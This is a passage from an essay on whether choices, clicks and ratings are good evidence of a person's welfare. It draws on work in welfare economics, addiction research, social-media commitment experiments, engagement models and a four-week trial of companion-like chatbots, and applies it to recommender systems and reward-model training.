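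Fumagalli raises two objections to the evidential account. First, it applies to rather few choices, since Hausman concedes that people often fail to meet its conditions. Second, when we cannot tell whether the conditions hold, someone who declines to adopt a theory of welfare has little other basis for judging what is good for the chooser. Platitudes about health and happiness do not help when theories of welfare disagree.

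The two sides disagree most directly about whether a preference can make something good for a person. Hausman and McPherson hold that preferring one thing to another never makes it better for you, whatever conditions we place on the preference. Fumagalli replies in part that well-informed, consistent preferences tend to bring people more of what matters to their welfare. That seems true, but it does not favour the constitutive claim, because defenders of the evidential claim would count preferences with that tendency as good evidence of what is good for people.

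Even if welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, developers still need to know how reliably choices indicate those preferences, because a log of choices records what people picked with whatever information they had at the time. Whether this account of welfare is correct therefore matters less to developers than one might expect.

### The strength of the evidence

Probability theory gives Sarch's demand for reliability a more exact form. Suppose that either A or B is better for a person, and the person chooses A. The strength of that choice as evidence that A is better is a ratio:

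P(choose A if A is better) / P(choose A if B is better)

Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. To update on a choice, we multiply our prior odds by this ratio. A ratio above 1 favours A, a ratio below 1 favours B, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose people choose A 80% of the time when A is better for them and 20% of the time when B is. Each choice of A then multiplies the odds that A is better by 4. If we start from even odds and see three independent choices of A, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of more than 98%.

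Now suppose that people choose A 90% of the time whichever option is better, perhaps because A is always at the top of the screen. The ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.9, which is 1, so after three choices of A the odds are still 1 to 1. A choice is evidence of what is better for someone only if they would have been less likely to make it had the other option been better. These choices are therefore not evidence that A is better, though they look more convincing than the others because people agree with each other more.

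Collecting more data does not fix this. A system might assume a ratio of 4 for each choice of A and treat each choice of B as equally strong evidence the other way. In ten choices there will typically be nine of A and one of B. The choice of B cancels one choice of A, leaving eight, so the system computes odds of 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1. After ten more such choices, its odds exceed four billion to 1, although the correct odds are still even.

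Even when the true ratio is 4, repeated choices may add less evidence than they seem to, because the calculation assumes that they are independent. Suppose that 80% of people know which of two options is better for them and always pick it, while the other 20% are mistaken and always pick the worse one. The probability that someone picks A three times is then 0.8 if A is better for them and 0.2 if B is. The ratio for all three choices is 4, the same as for one.

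Treating the standard choice model's scores as measures of welfare builds in an assumption of this sort. In the earlier example, 80% of people chose A, which gave a score gap of 1.39. The formula would predict that only 20% would choose A if B were better by the same amount, so the ratio is 4. In general, the ratio is the exponential of the score gap, which is above 1 whenever one option has the higher score. Fitting the formula to a million comparisons could change the size of the gaps, but it could not show that the choices carry no information about welfare.

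### How defeaters change the ratio

The table gives invented figures for four cases. In each, we start from even odds and see three independent choices of A.

| Influence on the choice | P(choose A if A is better) | P(choose A if B is better) | Ratio | Odds on A after three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 64 to 1 |
| Confusing descriptions of both options | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | about 3.4 to 1 |
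| A is the default, and few people change it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Sellers push whichever option is worse for the buyer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 to 8 |

Confusion weakens the evidence and an effective default cancels it. Both are undercutting defeaters, which move the ratio towards 1. In the last row, choosing A is evidence that B would have been better. An observer can conclude this only if they know the direction of the error, for example that financial advisers earn a larger commission on the worse product and steer buyers towards it.

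A rebutting defeater adds evidence against the conclusion without changing the likelihood ratio of the choice. Suppose someone chooses a food, which favours the food being good for them by a ratio of 4 to 1, and an allergy test then counts against it by a ratio of 1 to 20. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, we multiply their ratios, and even odds that the food is good for them become 1 to 5.

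Undercutting often works through what statisticians call *explaining away*. When we find a cause that would have produced an observation by itself, we have less reason to credit any other cause. Wentworth and Lorell, in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, apply this to how people learn about their own values. They suggest that the brain's reward signals, such as pleasure in a taste, are evidence about what we value, and that we form beliefs from this evidence much as we do about anything else.

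Their example is a first taste of escamoles. The eater enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then someone mentions that escamoles are ant larvae, and the eater feels disgust and thinks less of the dish. Someone else says that escamoles are very healthy, which raises the eater's opinion again without any new pleasure, because the eater already values health. Finally, the eater reflects that people seem to have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which they would feel whether or not eating insects conflicted with anything they valued. The eater therefore partly reverses the earlier downgrade, though some of the disgust may remain.

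As an illustration of the last step, the probability of disgust at an ordinary food might be 0.6 if the food conflicts with the eater's values and 0.1 if it doesn't, a ratio of 6. With insects, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.9, a ratio barely above 1. Disgust at insects would then be almost no evidence of a conflict with the eater's values, even though the feeling is just as strong.

Choices work in the same way. If a video starts automatically and the viewer watches it to the end, autoplay explains some of the viewing, so the viewing is weaker evidence of what the person wanted. The comparison is limited, however, because Wentworth and Lorell write about a person's values, which they distinguish from revealed preferences, and not about welfare. Also, the eater in their example knows firsthand about the aversion to insects, while a developer who has only a list of completed videos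 may not know which of them autoplay accounts for.

### Which choices count?

Economists have tried to identify in advance the choices that deserve little weight. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, contrast revealed preferences with *normative preferences*, which represent a person's actual interests. They list five circumstances in which the two are more likely to differ: passive acceptance of a default, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose benefits and drawbacks come at different times.

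The evidence on defaults comes from four companies that changed how employees joined a retirement savings plan. When employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% belonged to the plan six months after they were hired. When the company enrolled everyone who didn't opt out, between 86% and 96% belonged at six months. The change raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points. If the employees hired under the two rules were otherwise alike, at least half of them would have been in the plan under one rule and out of it under the other. For those people, membership is no evidence about whether the plan was good for them.

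Marketing can also make a choice weaker evidence of what is good for the chooser. Funds that track the same index of American shares hold nearly the same investments, but the most expensive charge about ten times as much as the cheapest. Beshears and colleagues think people pay the higher fees partly because of branding. They are less sure what to conclude about people who prefer Pepsi in blind tastings but buy Coke, since those people may enjoy drinking from a Coke bottle.

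Choices over time raise a different problem, because a person can reveal two conflicting preferences without misunderstanding anything. Suppose a task takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit a little later, and someone gives half weight to everything that isn't immediate. A week ahead, the effort counts as 2 and the benefit as 3, so they plan to do the task. On the day, the effort counts as 4 and the benefit still counts as 3, so they put it off. We can't tell from their behaviour alone which preference represents their interests.

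Beshears and colleagues describe six ways to get closer to normative preferences and recommend using them together. Analysts can model people's errors explicitly, make people choose without a default, give more weight to experienced choosers, average over many people, ask people what they want, or favour the choices of those with relevant training. Experience matters for credit cards, where new customers pay four times as much in fees as customers who have held an account for at least four years. The extra fees presumably reflect mistakes, such as paying late, rather than what new customers want.

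Averaging people's choices works only when their errors roughly cancel out. American workers often put too much of their retirement savings into their employer's shares, and on average they rate those shares as less risky than a diversified fund. If most people err in the same direction, averaging more portfolios doesn't remove the error.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) were more cautious. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, features of the setting that may affect what people choose but have no bearing on welfare, such as the order of a list. As Fumagalli explains, their rule ranks A unambiguously above B if the person never chooses B when A is available. If the choice between them varies with the ancillary conditions, the rule leaves the ranking open unless an observer can show that one of the choices was a mistake. To do so, the observer must show that the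 person misread the options, given the information available to them, and would otherwise have chosen differently.

If an employee would stay in the pension plan under one default and stay out under the other, the rule does not rank the two outcomes. This seems right, because the employee's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either. The rule can still be informative when choices vary within limits. If someone would pay between £10 and £15 for a ticket, depending on how the seller words the offer, we can at least put bounds on what the ticket is worth to them. Bernheim concedes that the method may not tell us much where inconsistency is widespread.

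A greater weakness for inferring welfare is that the rule detects only influences that vary. Suppose a user prefers a flattering answer to an honest one in every order, length and layout. The rule then ranks flattery unambiguously higher, unless somebody can show a misreading. But the user may have made all of these choices because they like praise, and would then have made them whether or not the praise was good for them.

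### Do people choose what they think will make them happier?

These proposals would be easier to assess if we knew how often people choose something other than what is best for them. Nobody has a direct measure of welfare to compare with choices, but Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, made a narrower comparison. They asked 2,699 people which option they would choose in hypothetical decisions, and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell University students.

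The 13 scenarios included a choice between two jobs. One paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half hours' sleep, and the other paid $140,000 and allowed six. Among the Denver patients who answered both questions, 87% gave the same answer to each. Another 12% thought they would be happier with more sleep but would take the money, and 1% said the opposite. The two answers matched for 92% of the national sample and 76% of the students.

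Across all the data, people chose the option they predicted would make them happier 83% of the time. The mismatches followed a pattern that simple carelessness would not explain. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, people favoured money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. As a check, Benjamin and colleagues also asked students to choose between an apple and an orange, where little except enjoyment is at stake. Only 5% of those who expected a difference in happiness gave conflicting answers.

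Asking the same person both questions may have exaggerated the gap by encouraging people to look for a contrast. When separate groups answered the two questions, the average difference in the share favouring an option fell from 10.8 percentage points to 7.4.

We can calculate likelihood ratios from the published figures, using predicted happiness in place of welfare. In one scenario, students chose between following their interests and a more practical career. About 92% of those who expected to be happier in the practical career chose it, but so did about 56% of those who expected to be happier following their interests. Choosing the practical career therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. Choosing to follow one's interests has a ratio of about 5.5, because few students did so unless they expected it to make them happier. Two answers to the same question can differ greatly in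 strength as evidence, and the overall agreement rate of 83% does not show this difference.

The study mainly tests what people aim at, not whether they judge well. A student who expects a career to make them happy may be wrong. The choices were also hypothetical, and happiness may not be the right standard. Hausman (2010), in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics*, argues that economists should not abandon preferences in favour of happiness, because the notion of happiness is too ambiguous and the objections to equating it with welfare are too serious. On that view, the students who chose the practical career may have been right about their own good, and the question about happiness may not have captured all of it.

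Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students about 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness was by far the best predictor of choice and alone accounted for 38% of the variation. Adding the other aspects raised this to 41%. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status all helped predict choice even after allowing for the student's own happiness. Some theories of welfare would count purpose and control as parts of a good life. The family's happiness is harder to classify, because a student who chooses for the family's sake may not be aiming at their own good.

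### Choices made for other people

Two of Hersch's examples show different ways the condition about aims can fail. A smoker knows that quitting would be better for her but smokes anyway, out of weakness of will. A mildly hungry woman gives her sandwich to a famished stranger, knowing that she will stay hungry. Both understand their options and choose the one that is worse for them. The smoker may well wish that she had chosen differently, but the woman with the sandwich has made no error to correct. Knowing more about how hungry the stranger is would make her more likely to give the sandwich away.

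Other-regarding choices therefore need a separate condition. Most of the remedies that Beshears and colleagues propose aim to remove mistakes, so they do not rule out generous choices. Requiring preferences to be informed does not rule them out either. Fumagalli lists informed preferences to sacrifice one's own welfare among the disputed cases for the theory, and holds that its defenders may take different positions on them.

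A recommender system can easily mistake clicks for evidence of what is good for the user. Suppose that a man whose mother has dementia spends his evenings reading about the disease. His clicks are frequent, deliberate and consistent, and he knows what he is reading. But if he would read the articles whether or not they did him any good, the likelihood ratio is 1, and his clicks are no evidence that the articles are good for him. A system that treats them as evidence will keep recommending articles about dementia, even on an evening when he wants a rest.

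The system may still have reason to do what the man wants when his choice is poor evidence of what is good for him. Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare, but that seems too strong for an assistant working for one person. If the man asks for help finding a care home, his request is reason enough to help him, even if the search makes him miserable.

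Paid raters choose answers for other people, so their choices fail Hausman and McPherson's self-interest condition. How strongly their choices indicate what is good for users depends on how many times more often they pick an answer when it is better for the user than when it is worse. That ratio depends on how much the raters know about the person who asked.

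## What does addiction do to the evidence?

Hersch's smoker knows that quitting would be better for her and lights a cigarette anyway. One such choice among many would hardly mislead an observer, but someone who smokes twenty cigarettes a day makes it more than seven thousand times a year. A system that counts acts will learn more from her smoking than from almost anything else she does. Addiction can therefore distort a record of behaviour out of proportion to the number of people addicted.

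### Wanting and liking

Research on addiction suggests that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are separate psychological facts, although Mill held that they were two names for the same one. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addictive drugs can increase *wanting*, the drive to seek a thing, without increasing *liking*, the pleasure of having it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews what researchers have learned since.

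The idea came from experiments on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that most researchers in the 1980s thought produced pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats never ate or drank of their own accord, but they still licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued food more but showed no more sign of enjoying it. Similarly, people given drugs that suppress dopamine say they want a reward less, but they don't say they like it less.

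According to Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes this system over-react in vulnerable people, and the change can last for years after they stop. The urges come in bursts, mostly when the person encounters a cue, such as a place where they used to take the drug. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving for most of a long flight, but start to feel it as landing approaches.

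The theory requires only that wanting the drug grow out of proportion to liking it. Robinson and Berridge reject, as a general claim, the common summary that addicts want the drug more and like it less. Liking sometimes falls, but there is little evidence that it usually does. In one ten-year study, people who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

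Addiction weakens choice as evidence of what a person enjoys. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man drinks on 60% of the evenings when he would enjoy it and on 15% of the evenings when he wouldn't. He is then four times as likely to drink when he would enjoy it. If he becomes addicted, those figures might rise to 95% and 90%, making him only about 1.06 times as likely. We would then learn almost nothing from each drink about whether he enjoys it.

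Addiction can also damage the link between choice and desire. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button gave a very low dose of cocaine and the other gave salt water. The users said that both were worthless and that they were pressing them equally often, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An observer who inferred a preference for that button would have predicted the next press well. But the cocaine button didn't look better to the users, so on the appearance reading of Mill, their presses are no evidence that it was better.

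Animals can even want something purely unpleasant. Researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion and motivation, whenever rats came near a rod that gave painful electric shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after a touch or two, but these rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm trained on their movements would infer that they valued being shocked. Robinson and Berridge think wanting without any liking is possible in human addiction, but only in a few extreme cases.

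Other researchers think addiction is mainly explained by withdrawal. In their view, people start taking a drug for pleasure and continue in order to escape the distress of stopping. If so, the choice to take another dose may be good evidence that the person will feel better today with it than without it, but it would be no evidence that their life goes better with the drug than it would have gone without it. Robinson and Berridge accept that withdrawal plays a part, but point out that people relapse months after it has passed and that withdrawal from cocaine can be fairly mild. They also doubt that habit, Mill's explanation for desire that outlasts pleasure, is enough to explain addiction, because people with addictions often have to find money and a seller in new ways each day, which takes planning and strong motivation.

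### Do addicts choose what they prefer?

Some economists deny that addictive choices are a special case. The best-known version of this view is *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy. In their model, a good is addictive if using it today makes a person want it more tomorrow. The person knows this and weighs today's pleasure against the later harms, including the stronger need. Someone in the model who takes up smoking may regret the harms, as a homeowner may regret the mortgage payments, but they have still chosen what they prefer overall.

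If Becker and Murphy are right about a person, that person's choices come close to meeting Hausman and McPherson's conditions. They know the consequences and weigh them sensibly, so even a heavy habit would be fair evidence that the drug's benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks.

If the theory of rational addiction is right, someone who knows that cigarettes will cost more next year will start cutting down now, because smoking less this year will make them need fewer next year. Several researchers have looked for these early responses, and some have taken them as support for the theory.

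Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, assume that addicts' use is often a mistake, that experience makes people sensitive to cues that trigger the mistake, and that addicts understand this weakness and manage it. For example, a man might walk home the long way to avoid passing a bar, but go in and drink whenever he does pass it. Becker and Murphy's planner would have no reason for the detour. On Bernheim and Rangel's account, the detour makes sense and is better evidence of what he prefers than his drinking is.

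People who see addiction as a choice point out that addicts respond to rewards and threats and can often resist. Robinson and Berridge agree that an addict is unlike the person in Aristotle's example of compulsion, whom a strong wind carries off. They describe addiction as a compulsion that works by distorting people's choices, and compare it with starvation. A starving person may refuse food several times, but few could refuse it every time.

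Someone who resists nearly every urge can still give in most weeks. If they resist each urge 95% of the time and face 20 urges in a week, their chance of getting through the week without giving in is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A log of purchases or clicks records only the lapses. If the person resists 19 urges and gives in to the twentieth, the log shows one purchase and no refusals.

We can decide between these views by testing whether people will pay to restrict their future options. Becker and Murphy's planner would not, because an option they expect to refuse does no harm, and one they expect to take is, in their own judgment, worth taking. But people who expect to give in to temptation may value a *commitment device*, such as an app that locks them out of another app.

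### An experiment with phone limits

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested this with social media in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as a combination of habit formation, where use today increases use later, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They randomized two treatments separately, one to measure each part.

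To measure habit formation, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the next three weeks.

The payments also tested whether people plan as Becker and Murphy suppose. Participants learned about them three weeks in advance, so forward-looking users should have begun to cut down at once, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down only about 12% as much as the economists' model predicts for people who take full account of habit formation, and may not have cut down at all. Yet they correctly predicted that the payments would have a lasting effect on their use, so they seem to have known that the apps were habit-forming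 without acting on it.

To measure self-control problems, Allcott and colleagues let some participants set daily time limits for each app, starting the next day. In most versions, users could not override a limit immediately. Setting limits was optional and unpaid, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. These results are hard to explain if people's use of the apps already reflects what they prefer overall.

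Earlier research found that people sometimes accept commitment contracts by mistake or to please the experimenter. That is less likely here because participants repeatedly set limits and kept them in place over 12 weeks, and because those who used the limits more tended to score higher on separate questions about addiction.

Demand for commitment shows that a person's plans conflict with their later choices, but not that the plans are right. Someone may resolve to give up their phone in the evenings and underestimate how much they need the company it provides. Still, the experiment gives modest support to the plans. Both treatments reduced behaviours associated with addiction, such as losing sleep to the phone. The payments also raised an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness,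 life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, but Allcott and colleagues argue that poor self-control accounts for more use than that, because each day's overuse also increases the next day's appetite. They fitted a model to the results of both treatments and estimated that, without self-control problems, people would use the apps 48 minutes a day less in the long run, a 31% reduction. This estimate relies on assumptions about the shape of demand and how quickly habits fade. It also assumes that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, which makes it conservative.

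Participants differ widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The brief also gives reasons for caution. The experiment took place early in the COVID-19 pandemic, before short videos became so common. The participants were volunteers with an average age of 34, and the surveys guided them through setting their limits. Reweighting the sample to resemble the American population increased the estimated effect of self-control problems.

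Since a cut of 48 minutes is 31% of daily use, people spend about 155 minutes a day on the apps and would choose to spend about 107. A system that treats every minute as wanted would therefore overstate how much use people want by about 45% on average. Scaling everyone's minutes down by a third would not fix this, because one person who spends three hours a day on the apps may want all three, while another may want only one.

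### A platform that wants its users to be happy

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that overuse would persist if a platform cared only about its users' happiness, and not about earning money from their attention, as long as it judged happiness by engagement. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and kindly refills the bowl, while the guest hopes that someone will take it away.

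In their model, a user watches one item after another and has two sides, one impulsive and one reflective. Kleinberg and colleagues count only what the reflective side gets out of a session as the user's benefit. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the user is still interested.
- *W* is the value of doing something else with the time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the user will still benefit from more.
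- *p* is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to watch another, so that the user continues without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. In the first, the user is still benefiting and gains v − W from each item on average. Once the benefit ends, the user would like to leave, but stays until an item fails to trigger the impulse. Each item in this second phase costs them W, because they get nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

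expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected net benefit is negative, the reflective side stays away from the platform altogether.

Suppose an item is worth 1.5, the alternative is worth 1, and the chance of still benefiting after each item is 0.8. The first phase then lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 items and brings a net benefit of 5 × (1.5 − 1) = 2.5. The table shows what happens as the platform chooses more moreish items.

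| Chance of impulsive continuation (p) | Items after the benefit ends | Session length | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 4 (if the user came) | 0, because the user stays away | −1.5 (if the user came) |

When p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, sessions grow by more than a fifth, and a platform that measures engagement records a success. But the user has lost almost all the benefit of visiting. The net benefit reaches zero at a p of about 0.71, where sessions average 7.5 items. Above that, the user quits without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user no better off than never visiting.

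Better videos could have produced the same growth. Suppose p stays at 0.5, but the improvement raises q from 0.8 to about 0.84. Sessions again lengthen from 6 items to 7.3, but now the net benefit rises from 1.5 to about 2.2. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these has happened.

The formula for session length doesn't include v. If each item were worth 3 instead of 1.5, a user with a p of 0.7 would have sessions of the same length, including the same 2.3 unwanted items, but would gain about 7.7 per visit instead of 0.17. In this model, the value of the items affects only whether the user visits.

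Moreishness is not always bad, because the videos that are hardest to stop watching may also be the most enjoyable. Suppose v is 1.5 plus p and the other numbers are unchanged. The user is best off when p is about 0.55, which gives sessions of about 6 items and a net benefit of about 4. A platform that maximizes session length will raise p to about 0.87, where sessions last nearly 12 items and the net benefit is zero. Engagement and benefit rise together at first, so a company could confirm the connection early on and keep relying on it after it has reversed.

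Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to detect the problem, such as inserting a break and counting how many users leave, or checking whether people visit less often as their sessions get longer. In their model, the reflective side decides whether to open the app, so opening it is good evidence that a visit is worthwhile on average, even though staying is not.

Addiction threatens that evidence too. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their model of moreishness does not capture full addiction, because it leaves out how past use changes a person's later needs. If cues trigger use, as Bernheim and Rangel suppose, a notification or a dull moment may lead someone to open the app by mistake. Users may also misjudge how long they will stay, and the control group in the phone experiment underestimated its future use by about 4%. In the worked example, someone who believes that p is 0.7 when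 it is 0.8 will keep coming back, watch 9 items at a time and lose 1.5 on every visit. The platform then records its longest sessions yet, with no users quitting.

### Four weeks with a companion-like chatbot

A chatbot can adopt whatever manner keeps a person talking, whereas a social media feed selects from existing material. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial of how people respond to a companion-like manner over time. The researchers used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers added to a language model's internal activity as it writes. Adding it made the model warmer and more personal, so that it joked, expressed feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. Subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

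The trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to a model with one of five levels of warmth. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about their emotional and personal lives or about British politics. After each conversation they rated the model on scales from 0 to 100.

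In the first session, people rated the companion-like versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the companion-like versions had gradually fallen and ratings of the distant ones had risen by about the same amount. People never found the companion-like versions noticeably more helpful.

Attachment moved the other way. Each week participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement was about 6 points higher for the companion-like versions. It rose over the month in every group, and somewhat faster in the companion-like ones. People who had used those versions were also about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Meanwhile, their sense that the model understood them declined.

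Kirk and colleagues then looked at how each person's ratings changed over time, treating the engagement and likeability ratings as liking and the sadness rating as wanting. Across all versions of the model, 23.0% of participants came to want it more while liking it less. Companion-like versions led to about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of the distant versions. There was one extra case for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a companion-like model instead of political conversations with a distant one.

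This attachment brought no measurable gain in emotional health. After four weeks, the difference between the companion-like and distant groups was 0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect over that period was very small. People's mood improved a little more after talking to a companion-like model than to a distant one, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

These findings resemble the pattern Robinson and Berridge describe, but they are much weaker evidence of addiction than a study of drug users would be. Most of the effects are a few points on a 100-point scale. The 23.0% includes anyone whose liking fell while their wanting rose, however slight the two changes were. The study measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and sadness is quite different from an urge that a cue sets off. People can be sad at the end of a holiday without feeling compelled to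 take another. The rise in sadness also came mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model.

Participants' attendance did not show that they wanted to return either, since the researchers paid them to attend. In Kirk and colleagues' one behavioural test, participants could use some of their own time at the end to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. The goodbye rate was highest for moderately companion-like models, but it was also high for the most distant one, so the companion-like and distant groups did not differ clearly overall. In a separate trial, 1,506 people talked to the model in only one session, and their odds of saying goodbye were about half as high. This suggests attachment grows with exposure, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials, so other differences could explain the result.

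### What single-session ratings leave out

The fall from 11 points to 4 is the most useful result for preference learning, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups and does not depend on how we define wanting. Developers usually collect ratings and comparisons of single, brief interactions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such data systematically overestimate how much people will approve of a companion-like manner over time.

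The companion-like versions were still ahead after four weeks, so early ratings overstated their advantage but got its direction right. The size of the advantage matters, though, whenever developers have to trade one quality against another. Suppose a more businesslike model has another merit that is consistently worth 6 points to users. Ratings from the first session would favour the companion-like model by 5 points, and ratings from the twentieth would favour the businesslike one by 2. A reward model fitted to first-session ratings would train the assistant to be more companion-like, which is the wrong direction for people who use it every day.

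This failure differs from the one in engagement data, where a heavy user's logs may already contain choices that addiction has distorted. A rater who compares two answers from an unfamiliar model has had no time to become attached to it, and their choice may be good evidence about which answer is better to receive once. The error comes from treating that choice as evidence about what is better for someone who will receive such answers for months. Developers can't find signs of dependence in single-session data, however carefully they clean it, because dependence takes repeated use to develop.

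Collecting the same comparisons later would solve only part of the problem. After a month, people know better whether a companion-like manner becomes tiresome, but by then some may choose it because they are attached to it, so their choices could reflect wanting more than liking. A single choice between two models combines wanting and liking, and Kirk and colleagues could separate them only because they asked separate questions about enjoyment and sadness at parting.

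### Why heavy use alone does not show addiction

Treating every heavy user as an addict would be just as much of a mistake. A translator may consult a dictionary a hundred times a day because the work requires it. In the Kleinberg model, long sessions can come from a high q, meaning that the user keeps benefiting for a long time. Even drug use often doesn't lead to addiction. Robinson and Berridge report that 25% to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and that fewer than 4% of those who receive opioids for pain go on to problematic use.

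Growing use is not enough to show addiction either. As Allcott and colleagues point out, habit formation can reflect learning or investment that benefits the user. Someone who practises the piano this month will probably play more next month, because they now play better. In the phone experiment, the effect of the payments persisted, which showed that use was habit-forming, but only the limits showed that people had trouble controlling it. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

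Allcott and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish addictive features of an app from merely engaging ones. Both increase the time people spend on the app. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if they would choose to keep it. Autoplay, for example, might be addictive for one person and engaging for another.

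People can use a product more than they would like and still be better off than without it. The economists estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 every three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Other estimates put Americans' benefit from a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. These benefit estimates rely on what people would pay or accept, so they partly assume that choices show what is good for people, which is the question here. Still, they illustrate the point, as does the user in the Kleinberg example when each item was worth 3.

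People with full self-control may also use a service heavily because everyone they know is on it. Allcott and colleagues describe research by Leonardo Bursztyn and others on people who would prefer that a platform did not exist but stay because leaving alone would cut them off from their friends. Their use is good evidence that being on the platform is better for them than being the only one off it. It is weak evidence about whether the platform's existence makes them better off, and a time limit would not help them.

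Suppose two people each talk to a chatbot for three hours a day. One is housebound, enjoys the conversations and would turn down a limit. The other has tried several times to cut down, no longer enjoys the conversations much, and would pay for a limit. If the company stores only the length of each session, its records for the two are identical. A rule that restricts heavy users would take something valuable from the first person, and a rule that rewards long sessions would make things worse for the second.

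## What happens when people choose on false beliefs?

People with perfect self-control still choose badly if they are wrong about what they are choosing. Someone who drinks poison believing it is medicine reveals a desire for health, not for poison.

Decision theorists treat a choice as the joint product of desire and belief. In the simplest version, a person picks the option with the highest perceived value:

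perceived value = sum, over possible outcomes, of (how likely the person thinks the outcome is) × (how much they want it)

Suppose the drinker values recovery at 10, staying ill at 0 and death at −1,000. They think the bottle has a 90% chance of curing them and will otherwise do nothing. Drinking then has a perceived value of 9, so they drink. An observer who knows that the bottle contains poison, and assumes that the drinker knows it too, has to conclude that the drinker would rather die than stay ill. But as in Hersch's arsenic example, a wish to recover combined with a false belief about the bottle explains the choice just as well.

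If the observer learns what the drinker believed, the act becomes good evidence of a desire to recover. False belief therefore does less damage to the evidence than addiction, which can make a choice almost uninformative. A mistaken choice is still evidence that the person wanted what they thought they were getting. The standard choice model treats it as evidence that they wanted what they actually got, because its formula has a score for each option but no term for beliefs.

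### Wanting a thing for its effects

False beliefs mainly distort desires for things we want for their effects. If a man takes a herbal tablet only because he thinks it prevents colds, he will stop wanting it once he learns that it doesn't. A woman who plays a song because she enjoys it has much less to be wrong about, and will probably still want to hear it whatever she learns about the singer or the record company.

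False beliefs can affect even what people want for its own sake. Someone may value a friend's company for itself when the friend is only after their money. They want a real friendship and wrongly believe they have one.

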